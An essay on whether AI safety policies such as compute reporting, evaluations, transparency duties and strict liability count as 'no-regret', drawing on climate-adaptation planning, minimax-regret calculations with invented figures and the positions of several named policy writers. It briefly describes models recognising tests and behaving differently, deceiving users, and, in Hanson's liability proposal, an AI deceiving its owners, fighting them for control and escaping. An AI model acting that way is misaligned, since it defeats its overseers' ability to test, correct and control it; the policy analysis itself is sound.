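# No-regret AI safety policies, tested against the record of climate adaptation

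## What "no regret" means and how to calculate it

A no-regret measure is a policy whose benefits exceed its full costs even if the feared danger never appears. The term comes from climate policy, where economists first used it for ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions that also save money, such as energy efficiency. Planners then applied it to adaptation, the work of adjusting buildings, farms, water supplies and cities to a changing climate. The standard example is a water company repairing its leaking pipes, which pays off whether or not rainfall declines.

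Some advocates of AI regulation make the same claim for requiring AI companies to report how much computing they do, testing what their models can do, and setting rules on what the companies must publish. They argue that people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become could still agree on these measures. Climate planners' experience is some reason for caution, because several no-regret measures proved expensive and a few increased the damage they were meant to prevent. Planners have also used the term "no-regret" loosely, and a policy can qualify under one definition but not another, so choosing a definition has to come before weighing the evidence.

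### The AI policies in question

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers use it to decide which developers a rule covers because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and compute is easier to measure than capability. A compute threshold is the amount above which a legal duty applies. This may be a reporting duty, which requires a company to give information to a government body, or a transparency duty, which requires it to publish the information. A government that gathers this information early, and hires people who understand it, keeps several options open for later, which policy writers call optionality.

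A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do that helps a developer or regulator judge its risk. Testers might check whether a model can help someone break into a computer network, or whether it deceives its users when deception would help it finish a task. Unlike a flood gate, a model may recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently than it does in ordinary use.

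A view of AI risk is a set of beliefs about how capable AI will become, how fast, and what could go wrong. One person expects a useful technology whose harms resemble those of earlier software. Another expects systems that outperform people at most work within a few years, and fears that criminals will misuse them or that nobody will be able to control them. They disagree about what could go wrong as well as how likely it is. In *Investment Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a World Bank paper on climate and infrastructure, Hallegatte, Shah and colleagues (2012) call uncertainty "deep" when analysts do not know or cannot agree on how the main forces work, the probabilities, or the value of the outcomes. Disputes about AI involve uncertainty of all three kinds.

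### What climate planners mean by the term

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines no-regret adaptation as adaptation from which society gains more than it spends, whether or not human activity changes the climate. The *Early VfM Adaptation Report*, a British guide to value for money in adaptation aid, adopts that definition. *Identifying adaptation options* (2007), a handbook from the UK Climate Impacts Programme (UKCIP), uses almost the same definition, describing no-regrets options as worthwhile "whatever the extent of future climate change". Its examples include fixing leaks and placing electrical controls above the likely height of a flood.

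Other definitions require less, or something different. Hallegatte and colleagues describe no-regret strategies as ones that yield benefits even when forecasts prove wrong. Taken literally, this ignores cost, though their leading example, leak control, passes a cost-benefit test. *Degrees of Change*, a report by a Canadian advisory body, defines no-regret options as those that reduce risks from the present climate, so even a very expensive sea wall would qualify. Martin (2023), in *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, compared the definitions of three British bodies. One of them, the Adaptation Sub-Committee, used a single definition for no-regret and low-regret measures. They must be cost-effective today, depend less on precise climate projections, and bring side benefits or at least "no hard trade-offs" with other policies. The IPCC's definition has no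 condition about trade-offs, but requiring "less" dependence on projections is much weaker than requiring no dependence at all.

A measure can also be worth its cost today without being worth it in every possible future. A reservoir sized for present rainfall may be worth building now but prove far too large if the climate becomes drier. The *Early VfM Adaptation Report* warns that planners who deal only with present weather risks will end up with maladaptation, meaning action intended to reduce climate harm that instead increases it, moves it to others or creates a new harm.

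The same guide finds no agreed definition of "low-regret" and gives four candidates: measures that are nominally no-regret but carry opportunity or transaction costs; measures that are probably worth doing already and will help more later; cheap measures with large benefits if the climate changes; or anything robust or flexible. Some studies rate an option low-regret while others rate the same option high-regret, depending on whether the analysts considered future uncertainty. UKCIP defines a low-regret measure as one with low cost now and possibly large benefits under future change. This definition is the clearest and the easiest to apply to AI, where a low-regret measure loses a little if the risk never appears and gains much if it does. A win-win measure has benefits besides protection against the danger. A green roof, for example, absorbs heavy rain and cuts the energy a building needs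 for heating and cooling.

Land-use planning shows that the labels are hard to apply consistently. UKCIP lists avoiding construction on flood plains as no-regrets and, a page later, restricting development in flood-prone areas as low-regrets. Hallegatte and colleagues give limits on building in flood-prone areas as an example of a no-regret strategy. In their next paragraph, they use restrictive urban planning as an example of a reversible strategy and concede that it is "not costless", because it may stop profitable construction. If no flood came, a landowner who had been kept from building would have reason to regret the policy.

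### Hallegatte's five methods

No-regret strategies, which bring benefits under every forecast, are one of five methods for coping with uncertainty that the French economist Stéphane Hallegatte listed in *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2008). The others are reversible and flexible options, safety margins, soft strategies, and shorter decision horizons. Such methods are useful because forecasts can differ widely. Hallegatte and colleagues later cited two climate models for Ghana, one projecting 20% more rain by the end of the century and the other 30% less, so a dam designed for either forecast may be unsuited to the actual climate.

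Reversible options keep down the price of being wrong. If a city refuses to let developers build on land that may flood, and the land later proves safe, it can grant permission almost overnight. If it allows the building and the land proves dangerous, it must choose between moving people out and protecting them, and both are costly. Economists capture this difference by adding option value to the usual sum:

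*extended net benefit = expected net benefit + value of options created − value of options destroyed*

Hallegatte and colleagues give the example of renewable energy research, which may lose money on its own but still be worth funding because it makes rapid emissions cuts possible later. The argument for keeping options open in AI policy has the same form. It also has the same weakness, because keeping options open is valuable only if some of the uncertainty clears up with time.

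Safety margins make sense where extra capacity is cheap to add at the design stage and expensive to add later. Copenhagen's water managers plan drains for 70% more runoff than today, to allow for both population growth and heavier rain. Soft strategies rely on institutions and finance rather than construction. Hallegatte's lecture slides, *Adaptation, Uncertainty, and Climate Change*, contrast early warning, evacuation and insurance with sea walls and dikes. Planners can also shorten the period each decision covers, so that it depends less on the distant climate, as foresters do when they choose species that can be harvested sooner.

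A robust policy does acceptably well under many assumptions, though it may not be the best under any of them. In a made-up example from the World Bank paper, a government must control floods and supply irrigation below a forested catchment. One medium-sized dam gives the best result if the climate and logging continue as before, but does real damage if rain becomes heavier. Two smaller dams with some forest management do fairly well in all four futures that the planners consider. A robust policy can still fail the stricter no-regret test, because a government might tolerate a loss in one future.

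### Regret as a quantity

In decision theory, regret is the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded in the same circumstances. For an option *a* and a state of the world *s*,

*regret(a, s) = highest payoff available in s − payoff of a in s*

The American statistician Leonard Savage developed the idea in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951) and *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first edition 1954). He preferred the word "loss", because "regret" suggests a feeling, and the chooser may never find out what the better option was. Minimax regret means picking the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

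The rule is less pessimistic than it sounds, because it makes tests worth having if somebody is prepared to act on the results. Savage imagines a man with a ladder that may be defective. He loses 1 if he replaces it. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. A man who only guards against the worst outcome replaces the ladder no matter how many tests suggest that it is sound, because no fallible test removes the chance of losing 10. Under the regret rule, replacing a sound ladder carries a regret of 2, since he loses 1 when he could have gained 1, and using a defective one carries a regret of 9. Acting on an accurate test brings both regrets close to zero on average.

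An option with small regret can still leave large harm, because regret compares it only with the other options on the list, and all of them may be bad. Hallegatte and colleagues describe a study of a planned reservoir in northern Greece. Analysts worked out the best size under each of 19 climate models, then calculated the cost of building for one model when another was right. The smallest worst-case cost for any size was 0.4%. Yet even with the best possible dam, climate change could cut the value of the water supply by up to 30%.

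### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They give the net benefit of three AI policies, compared with having no policy, if the risk from AI turns out to be small, moderate or high. Reporting means a duty to disclose training compute to a government office. Licensing requires companies to get permission before they train or release the most powerful models. General preparedness means spending on things like hospital capacity and computer security, which help in many kinds of emergency.

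| Policy | Small risk | Moderate risk | High risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | −1 | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Licensing | −10 | 2 | 40 | 12 |
| General preparedness | 2 | 4 | 6 | 34 |
| No policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Only preparedness is strictly no-regret, because it yields a gain in every column. Reporting is low-regret because it loses 1 if the risk is small and gains 3 or 5 otherwise, while licensing is neither no-regret nor low-regret.

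For the regrets, take the best figure in each column (2, 4 and 40) and subtract each policy's own figure. Preparedness has no regret if the risk is small or moderate, but under high risk it yields 6 where licensing would have yielded 40, a regret of 34. Reporting's worst regret is 35, also under high risk. Licensing does worst under small risk, where the government loses 10 when it could have gained 2, a regret of 12. A government that follows minimax regret therefore chooses licensing, the policy with the biggest possible loss in the table, over the only one that never loses. (Savage also allows the chooser to draw lots between options, which would bring the figure down to about 9. Governments seldom settle licensing laws by lottery.)

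A government could adopt two of the policies together, but that result assumes it picks only one. If the benefits of preparedness and licensing add up, the combination gives −8, 6 and 46. The best figures in the three columns are then 2, 6 and 46, so we have to recalculate every regret.

| Policy | Regret, small risk | Regret, moderate risk | Regret, high risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
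| Reporting | 3 | 3 | 41 | 41 |
| Licensing | 12 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| General preparedness | 0 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Preparedness and licensing | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| No policy | 2 | 6 | 46 | 46 |

The combination has the smallest maximum regret, 10. A government that adopted preparedness alone and then faced a high risk would have a regret of 40, all of it from the missing licence rule. Its spending on preparedness would still have brought in 6, so it could regret stopping at a no-regret measure without regretting the measure itself.

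Adding policies together can also hide a measure that fails the test. Reporting and preparedness combined come to 1, 7 and 11, so the package is no-regret even though reporting on its own loses money under small risk. A legislator could get almost any modest cost past the test this way. Judging each measure by what it adds to the rest would expose the problem.

### How far to trust the rule

Minimax regret does not use probabilities. Someone who assigns a 90% probability to the risk being small and 5% to each of the other cases expects a loss of 6.9 from licensing and a gain of 2.3 from preparedness. That person has no obvious reason to care that licensing has the smaller maximum regret. Savage thought the rule tolerable mainly where the largest regret it leaves is small compared with what is at stake under the other options. He called it at best a rule of thumb, and in the preface to the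 1972 edition he included minimax rules among the statistical devices he considered "ill-founded".

He also discusses an objection from the statistician Herman Chernoff, that adding an option can change the choice even when nobody wants the new option. The invented figures in the first table show this if we add a subsidy for AI companies that yields 30 if the risk is small, 0 if it is moderate and −60 if it is high. The subsidy has a maximum regret of 100 and is the worst choice available. But it raises the best figure under small risk from 2 to 30, which raises licensing's regret under small risk from 12 to 40. Preparedness, whose maximum regret is still 34, now has the lowest maximum. Whoever draws up the list of options therefore has a good deal of influence over the result.

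Savage's more promising use for the rule is in group decisions. He imagines people who must act together, like a jury, and who share values but disagree about the facts. Each member works out how much each option would lose, given his or her own beliefs, and the group chooses the option whose largest such loss is smallest. This resembles the problem AI policymakers face if the columns stand for views of AI risk. Savage himself found serious faults in this use of the rule. He called it "flagrantly undemocratic", because an opinion held by one member counts as much as one held by all the others. Members also have a motive to misstate their beliefs, and someone has to decide which opinions are reasonable enough to include. The assumption of shared values is also doubtful in disputes about AI.

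### Costs that claims of no regret tend to omit

The calculation so far takes the payoffs as given, but in practice most of the disagreement is about the payoffs, even for something as familiar as a flood defence. Hallegatte and colleagues estimated the benefit of defences that would protect New Orleans against the strongest hurricanes and cost about $20 billion to build. The benefit ranged from $0.6 billion to $140 billion, depending on the discount rate, the probability of a storm, the damage counted and the weight given to poorer victims. With a range that wide, an analyst can make a bad investment look like a no-regret one by leaving something out.

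Leaving out changes in behaviour can undermine a no-regret claim more than any other omission. A flood defence may attract people and property to the land behind it, which makes a later failure worse. This is known as the levee effect. Hallegatte and colleagues note that the same defence may also bring jobs and income, and that such effects could easily double or halve the expected benefit. In AI policy, regular reports on training compute could give officials false comfort. Suppose officials believe the risk is under control and put off stronger action, and that the resulting harm under high risk is 6. The benefit of reporting in that case falls from 5 to −1, and its full row becomes −1, 3, −1. Reporting is then no longer even low-regret, because it makes a loss in the case that was supposed to justify the expense. Its largest regret in the first table rises to 41, one more than for having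 no policy. The 6 is invented, like the other figures, and we would need evidence to know whether reporting has this effect at all.

Administration, including the time people spend writing and reading reports, is easier to forget. The *Early VfM Adaptation Report* lists transaction costs and institutional barriers among the explanations for why, if no-regret options pay for themselves, nobody has taken them already.

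Another of its answers is lost alternatives. Some farming methods that look free of regret take land out of production or need extra labour at the start, and a measure with a positive return may return less than something else the same money could buy. Comparing a measure only with doing nothing does not show this. In the first table, reporting beats no policy under two of the three views, but preparedness beats reporting under all three. If an office had the staff for only one of the two, choosing reporting would be a mistake whatever the risk turned out to be.

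A no-regret policy can also harm third parties. Hallegatte's slides list better building norms as a no-regret strategy, but a few slides later, on Paris, they show stricter norms raising construction costs and rents, shrinking homes, and making it harder for households of modest means to find housing. Total benefits may still exceed total costs, but the tenants who pay higher rents are not necessarily the people the norms protect. An AI rule could similarly harm small companies if they couldn't absorb the cost of compliance as easily as large ones.

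The difficulty of reversing a measure is easy to overlook because it adds no cost at the start. *Degrees of Change* gives the example of coastal defences. Once they are built, governments have little incentive to discourage building along the seafront, and every new house makes it harder to abandon the wall. This belongs under options destroyed in the formula for extended net benefit. A reporting office is easier to close than a sea wall is to abandon, but it too acquires staff and a budget, and companies will have already paid to comply with its rules. An honest estimate would include the cost of closing it.

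## The case for AI policies that hold under every view of the risk

Advocates of no-regret AI policies argue that some measures would help in very different futures, so a government can adopt them before anyone knows which one is coming. They seldom fill in payoff tables like the ones above. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a detailed version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

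Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, because companies, hospitals and public offices take that long to reorganise around a new technology. They expect people to stay in control of AI, and worry more about inequality, concentrated power and people who use AI for harmful ends than about losing control. Other researchers fear a superintelligence, an AI system better than the best humans at everything, which its makers might be unable to control. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this but admit they could be wrong, so they looked for policies that would work either way.

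### Why they reject compromise and calculation

If superintelligence is the danger, it seems safest to let only a few closely watched organisations hold the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach nonproliferation, and their examples include export controls, licences and bans on open models, whose files anyone can download and alter. If the danger is concentrated power, the same restrictions make it worse, because they leave fewer competitors. Wide access lets more people use AI to defend themselves, but it also allows a dangerous system to spread. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt that a compromise between the two approaches will work. No compromise is needed for measures that help against both dangers, as they believe transparency does.

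The other obvious approach is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results, so that an outcome worth *U* with a 10% chance counts as 0.1 × *U*. Insurers can do this for car accidents because they have records of many earlier ones, and poker players can do it because they know the deck. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable record or model for an AI catastrophe, and forecasters' personal estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. The values of the outcomes are just as uncertain. A restriction on AI might do good or harm, and some people count human extinction as a loss so large that it outweighs everything else. Nobody knows how to value a limit on freedom that rests on beliefs many reasonable people reject. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many of the scholars who opposed a California safety bill in 2024 were motivated by this last concern. They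 thought the state was exceeding its authority on weak grounds.

Narayanan and Kapoor would instead judge policies by their robustness, preferring measures that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. This standard is weaker than the strict definition of no regret, because an expensive measure that helps slightly would pass. Minimax regret would not solve their problem, since it still relies on payoffs, which they consider as doubtful as the probabilities. They acknowledge that lawmakers writing a transparency rule must balance the interests of industry against those of outsiders, but treat this as mostly separate from the question of risk. A no-regret claim, however, depends on that balance as much as on the risk.

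They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty itself. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor think the danger of an AI system catastrophically pursuing the wrong aims may be similar, because research could show whether the assumptions behind it hold for real systems. If so, a policy that produces evidence has the option value described earlier, in addition to the benefit of any harm it prevents. But they doubt that evidence will ever fully reconcile the two camps in the wider dispute.

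### The policies they call "no regret"

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage when it does. They sort resilience policies into four groups and call three of them "no regret" because they expect those three to help whatever happens with AI. The first of the three protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and equitable labour markets. The second builds knowledge and capacity through research on AI risks, transparency duties for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI. The third contains more direct safeguards: early warning systems, defences against known AI risks, help for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI, legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and duties to report accidents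 and other harmful events.

The remaining policies spread AI, and control over it, more widely. They include promoting competition, releasing open models, making AI widely available for defence, and having several regulators rather than one. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that these policies might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously for now while being ready to change course. That advice is sound for the number of regulators, which a legislature can change, but it works badly for open models because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

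The other policies vary in how well they fit the "no regret" label. Early warning of cyberattacks would be useful in almost any future, but "equitable labour markets" could cover questions about wages and unions on which political parties disagree for reasons unrelated to AI. Many people could therefore regret a policy even if it made sense under every view of AI risk.

They do not extend the label to nonproliferation. They argue that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, and that enforcement would need more and more surveillance as training became cheaper. If many products relied on the same few models, a single flaw could also expose them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. In their view, the case for licensing depends on the superintelligence theory, and licensing would do damage if the theory were wrong.

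### What two opposed camps both endorse

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast in the form of a story, predicted that superhuman AI would have a bigger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It came out in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, and readers treated the two as rivals. At a workshop that July, people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the *AI 2027* authors (Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland) revised until they agreed with it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

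They still disagree widely about the longer term. The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and cheaper. Kokotajlo's median date for it was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. All three expect progress to accelerate sharply once AI can do AI research by itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody can build such a system purely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from long experience of the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

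Both sides nevertheless endorse the following measures:

- Developers of the most advanced models should have a legal duty to disclose their safety measures.
- Independent auditors should evaluate those models regularly during training and again at the end.
- Governments should strengthen protection for whistleblowers and give independent safety researchers a legal safe harbour.
- Developers should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe to use.
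- Governments should hire technical experts to follow the industry and help evaluate models, especially where national security is at stake.

The Asterisk article's joint recommendations also include more research into alignment, the problem of training AI to act as people intend. The article opposes letting current AI systems control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions by themselves. It also calls for news of safety incidents and new capabilities to reach the public quickly, so that no company can automate its own research in secret. It describes many such actions as "sensible in any possible future world".

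### How much the agreement proves

Agreement between people who expect such different futures is some evidence that a policy is robust. Each camp sees a gain in the column of the earlier tables that matches the future it expects, and each has reason to notice the costs that matter most there. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to a disclosure rule that entrenched the biggest companies. Kokotajlo and his co-authors on *AI 2027* would probably object to one that reassured officials while a dangerous system was in training. Their reasons for wanting disclosure also differ somewhat. Kokotajlo and his co-authors fear a rapid, hidden jump in capability, while Narayanan and Kapoor want to know more about how people use AI and how it fails. If one reason turns out to be mistaken, the other may still hold.

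This is still weak evidence. The Asterisk statement gives the views of a handful of people, who call the measures beneficial without saying how large the benefit would be, what the measures would cost, who would pay, or what else the money could buy. Savage's rule for group decisions requires each side to work out how much it could lose from every option, and neither did. People can also agree on "transparency" more easily than on which documents a company must publish and how soon.

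The statement leaves out some views of AI risk. Everyone who wrote it expects AI to matter at least as much as the internet, so nobody represented people who think AI will disappoint. Nobody represented people who think almost any AI law will do more harm than good, either.

Opposed camps can also share a mistake. Both sides' case for disclosure depends on somebody reading what companies publish and acting on it. If nobody does, disclosure fails under either view of AI, and the agreement between the camps would not reveal the problem.

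A larger group reached similar conclusions about policy. Bommasani, Singer and 21 colleagues (2025) wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* at the request of the state's governor. They note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm, but favour transparency, outside evaluation of models, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful events. They take no position on any particular bill. The two groups overlap, however. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer, has since worked with Narayanan and Kapoor, and Narayanan commented on a draft. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who takes the extreme risks much more seriously, also commented on a draft, though commenting does not imply endorsement.

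### Preparing before the danger is clear

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, rest their case on how long governments take to prepare. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, both of the Institute for Law & AI, begin with four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years.
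2. Its capabilities, benefits and risks are profoundly uncertain, and so is the best way to manage them.
3. A technology with such important civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments will need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The fourth assumption makes preparation urgent. A government cannot quickly recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways of testing models, or design powers that are both flexible and lawful. If it waits until the danger is obvious, it may act too late, or so clumsily that it harms companies without protecting anyone. If it prepares early, it can still decide later to do nothing. Winter and Bullock say early preparation makes sense for people with very different hopes and fears. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects the United States to take over the development of advanced AI in a vast government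 project, while the crypto pioneer Vitalik Buterin wants to keep development decentralised. Winter and Bullock argue that both would be better off with a government that understood the technology.

They would use reporting duties to collect sensitive information and transparency duties for other information, and add audits once both were working. They also want whistleblower protection, secure information sharing within and between governments, more government testing of models, and security standards to stop spies from stealing the models. Governments would hire more experts and could keep a reserve of private-sector specialists for emergencies. Regulators, rather than legislators, would define which models a law covers, so they could update the definition as the technology changed. Congress would not override state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

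Winter and Bullock say that their measures would impose only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. They accept that taxpayers would bear a cost, but think it should count for little. They believe governments should be willing to spend an "almost unlimited amount of money" on keeping options open. They argue that a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the spending many times over, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money.

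A programme with a 5% chance of working breaks even if its benefit, when it works, is 20 times its cost. If the stakes are as large as those of the Industrial Revolution, a well-designed programme might easily exceed that ratio. But someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would need a benefit a million times the cost, and someone who thinks it is zero would never fund it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject this kind of calculation. The two pairs of writers recommend many of the same policies, but they disagree about what makes a policy worth having.

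The first assumption therefore excludes some views of AI risk. Winter and Bullock do not defend it, and they concede that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off. Bullock (2026) later wrote that the strategy beats the status quo "under most worldviews", and declined to argue with anyone certain that very advanced AI will not arrive in our lifetimes. This is a claim of low regret, which is plausible if the spending is modest, but an almost unlimited budget could lead to very large regret if AI stalls.

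They also argue that supporters of a treaty against advanced AI development should back the smaller measures while campaigning for the treaty, because it has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

### Making damages rise with the danger

The economist Robin Hanson proposes a different kind of robust policy in *Foom Liability*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, its aims change, and it escapes its owners' control before they notice anything wrong. Hanson is less worried about this than many people, but he doesn't want policy to depend on his or anyone else's estimate of the risk. He looks for a rule that has large benefits if the risk is high and few downsides if it is low.

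No court could collect damages after human extinction, so Hanson aims at near misses. He thinks that for every complete disaster there would be many partial ones, such as an AI that tries to deceive its owners and fails. If owners had to pay heavily for those, they would also take more care to avoid the worst case. The liability would be strict, as it is for people who use dynamite or keep tigers, so an owner would have to pay even after taking reasonable care. Owners would also need insurance, because the damages could exceed their wealth. Hanson sets the amount by a formula:

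*D = (M + H) × F^N*

*D* is the damages owed and *H* is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers choose *M*, a fixed sum above zero, and *F*, a multiplier above one. *N* is the number of the following conditions that contributed to the harm: the AI was improving itself, it acted as an agent, it handled a wide range of tasks, it intentionally deceived people, its owners monitored it negligently, its values changed greatly, it fought its owners for control of itself, or it stole property.

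Suppose, with invented figures, that the harm is $10 million, *M* is $1 million and *F* is 2. The owner owes $11 million with none of the conditions, $44 million with two, and about $2.8 billion with all eight.

The main attraction of Hanson's rule as a robust policy is that its largest payments come due only when something alarming has happened, whereas a reporting duty costs a company much the same whether AI is dangerous or not. The rule would still cost companies money in a low-risk world, because they would have to buy the insurance. Many current AI systems are also already agents that handle a wide range of tasks, and if both features contributed to an ordinary accident, the damages would quadruple in the example above.

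In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) referred to an incident closer to the ones Hanson had in mind, in which about a thousand AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A court applying the formula would have to decide how many of the eight conditions had contributed, and each one it accepted would multiply the damages again.

People would still disagree about the risk under this rule, and those who fear a runaway AI will want a high value of *F* while those who don't will want a low one. Hanson would regard that as progress, because they would be arguing over two numbers instead of whether to act. He quotes a cautious endorsement from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about AI, who could see the scheme "actually helping" if it applied worldwide. Bullock thinks a similar liability proposal from the legal scholar Gabriel Weil is compatible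 with his own strategy.

### The positions in late 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think the pace of human and organisational change will limit its effects. But they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and have founded a research organisation to test for it regularly. In its first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

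They call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks today, and want it to become central. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If that is right, society will need defences that work after dangerous capabilities have spread, whether or not people think spreading them was wise.

The *AI 2027* group has moved towards much stronger measures. Kokotajlo now puts the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published in July, recommends that governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Its plan would also make all AI research public, whereas Winter and Bullock list protecting companies' research secrets among the measures that keep options open. The two camps can agree on whistleblower protection and still disagree strongly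 about what a government should do with a whistleblower's report.

The table below gives the main policies, who claims that they hold across different views of the risk, and why.

| Policy | Who calls it robust | On what ground |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Narayanan and Kapoor; both camps in Asterisk; Winter and Bullock | Outsiders can check safety claims, and lawmakers can write better rules later |
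| Reporting duties | Winter and Bullock; Narayanan and Kapoor for harmful events | Officials learn about dangers and gain practice in handling sensitive information |
| Independent audits | Both camps in Asterisk; Winter and Bullock | Someone other than the developer checks the safety measures |
| Whistleblower protection | Narayanan and Kapoor; both camps in Asterisk; Winter and Bullock | Employees can reveal dangers at little cost to innovation |
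| Government expertise | Narayanan and Kapoor; both camps in Asterisk; Winter and Bullock | It takes years to build and would improve many possible decisions |
| Research on AI risks | Narayanan and Kapoor; both camps in Asterisk | It reduces uncertainty, and nobody has yet solved alignment |
| Early warning and defences | Narayanan and Kapoor | They limit damage whatever course AI takes |
| Support for a free press and equitable labour markets | Narayanan and Kapoor | Societies also face shocks that have nothing to do with AI |
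| Protection of models from theft | Winter and Bullock | A government cannot control a model that a foreign rival has stolen |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Hanson | Damages are highest where the warning signs are strongest |
| Open model releases | Nobody; Narayanan and Kapoor recommend them with caution | They help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control |

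## The case that every AI policy carries some regret

Two groups of critics reject the claim that reporting duties, transparency duties and similar rules are worth having whatever one believes about AI risk. One group doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe, or distrusts the government that would regulate it, and expects the burdens of even modest rules to outweigh their benefits. The other thinks the danger is so great that modest rules do harm by making people feel safer than they are.

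### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a libertarian policy writer, argues for "permissionless innovation", under which companies may build and sell AI without asking anyone first. According to Winter and Bullock, he wants government to do little beyond enforcing existing laws and helping industry write voluntary standards. Thierer writes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control, on the grounds that something so powerful needs central management. Huddleston takes a similar view in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. She thinks people have found better ways to balance such risks than shutting down innovation.

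History gives this argument some support, and much of the evidence comes from Winter and Bullock themselves. Heavy regulation arguably made nuclear power too expensive to compete, and they think hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that cheaper reactors would have prevented. In 1992 Congress tried to get ahead of home music taping with the Audio Home Recording Act, but the personal computer made most of the act obsolete almost at once. The hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. Losses from holding back a technology, as with nuclear power, are also easy to leave out of a no-regret calculation, because nobody tallies the benefits it would have brought.

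They reply that Thierer tacitly assumes AI will not become very powerful. However badly governments handled nuclear power stations, almost nobody wants private citizens to be free to buy nuclear weapons. If AI acquires military uses on that scale, governments will regulate it, and a libertarian who accepts this has a selfish reason to want competent officials.

That is a good reply to anyone who opposes all preparation. It is much weaker against someone who thinks AI of that kind isn't coming, and it does not show that any particular reporting duty is worth the burden it imposes. Winter and Bullock also concede that detailed rules for nuclear weapons would probably have been foolish before anyone was building the weapons, and a sceptic thinks we are at roughly that stage with superintelligence.

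### New powers looking for a use

An agency with expert staff, a budget and regular company reports has a motive to find problems that need its attention. Winter and Bullock call this the objection about "giving the government a hammer", and accept that they cannot rule it out. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency, and that hiring experts, testing models and collecting information do not give it the power to ban or punish. They admit that reporting duties could grow until they did real harm to innovation, and that loosely written whistleblower laws could help employees steal trade secrets.

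Political supervision is a weak safeguard when the politicians themselves misuse power. Winter and Bullock think the government did so in the dispute between the Department of War and the AI company Anthropic, when it used powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. They therefore leave broader emergency powers off their list, and suggest that officials should use only AI systems built to refuse illegal orders. But the example also counts against the sceptics, because the government already had those powers, and refusing to fund a testing office would not have removed them. The same is true of the export controls it used in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

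Their proposal to let regulators decide which models a law covers raises a different worry, that unelected officials would make decisions that belong to Congress. Winter and Bullock accept some loss of democratic control in exchange for speed, arguing that the alternative may be worse. A government caught by surprise, they say, could take over AI development in an emergency with hardly any public consent.

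Other critics would leave most of the work to private bodies. Dean Ball has proposed private governance for advanced AI, and Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of private regulators. Winter and Bullock point out that both schemes need a capable government office to license or supervise those bodies. A group of companies can also write good safety standards but have no way to make a rival follow them. I expect few defenders of these schemes would dispute either point, so the disagreement is about how large the government office should be.

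### Costs that favour large companies

A fixed cost weighs more on a small company than a large one. A hypothetical compliance cost of $2 million a year is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion and 20% for one that takes in $10 million. Large companies could therefore gain from a rule they publicly call a burden.

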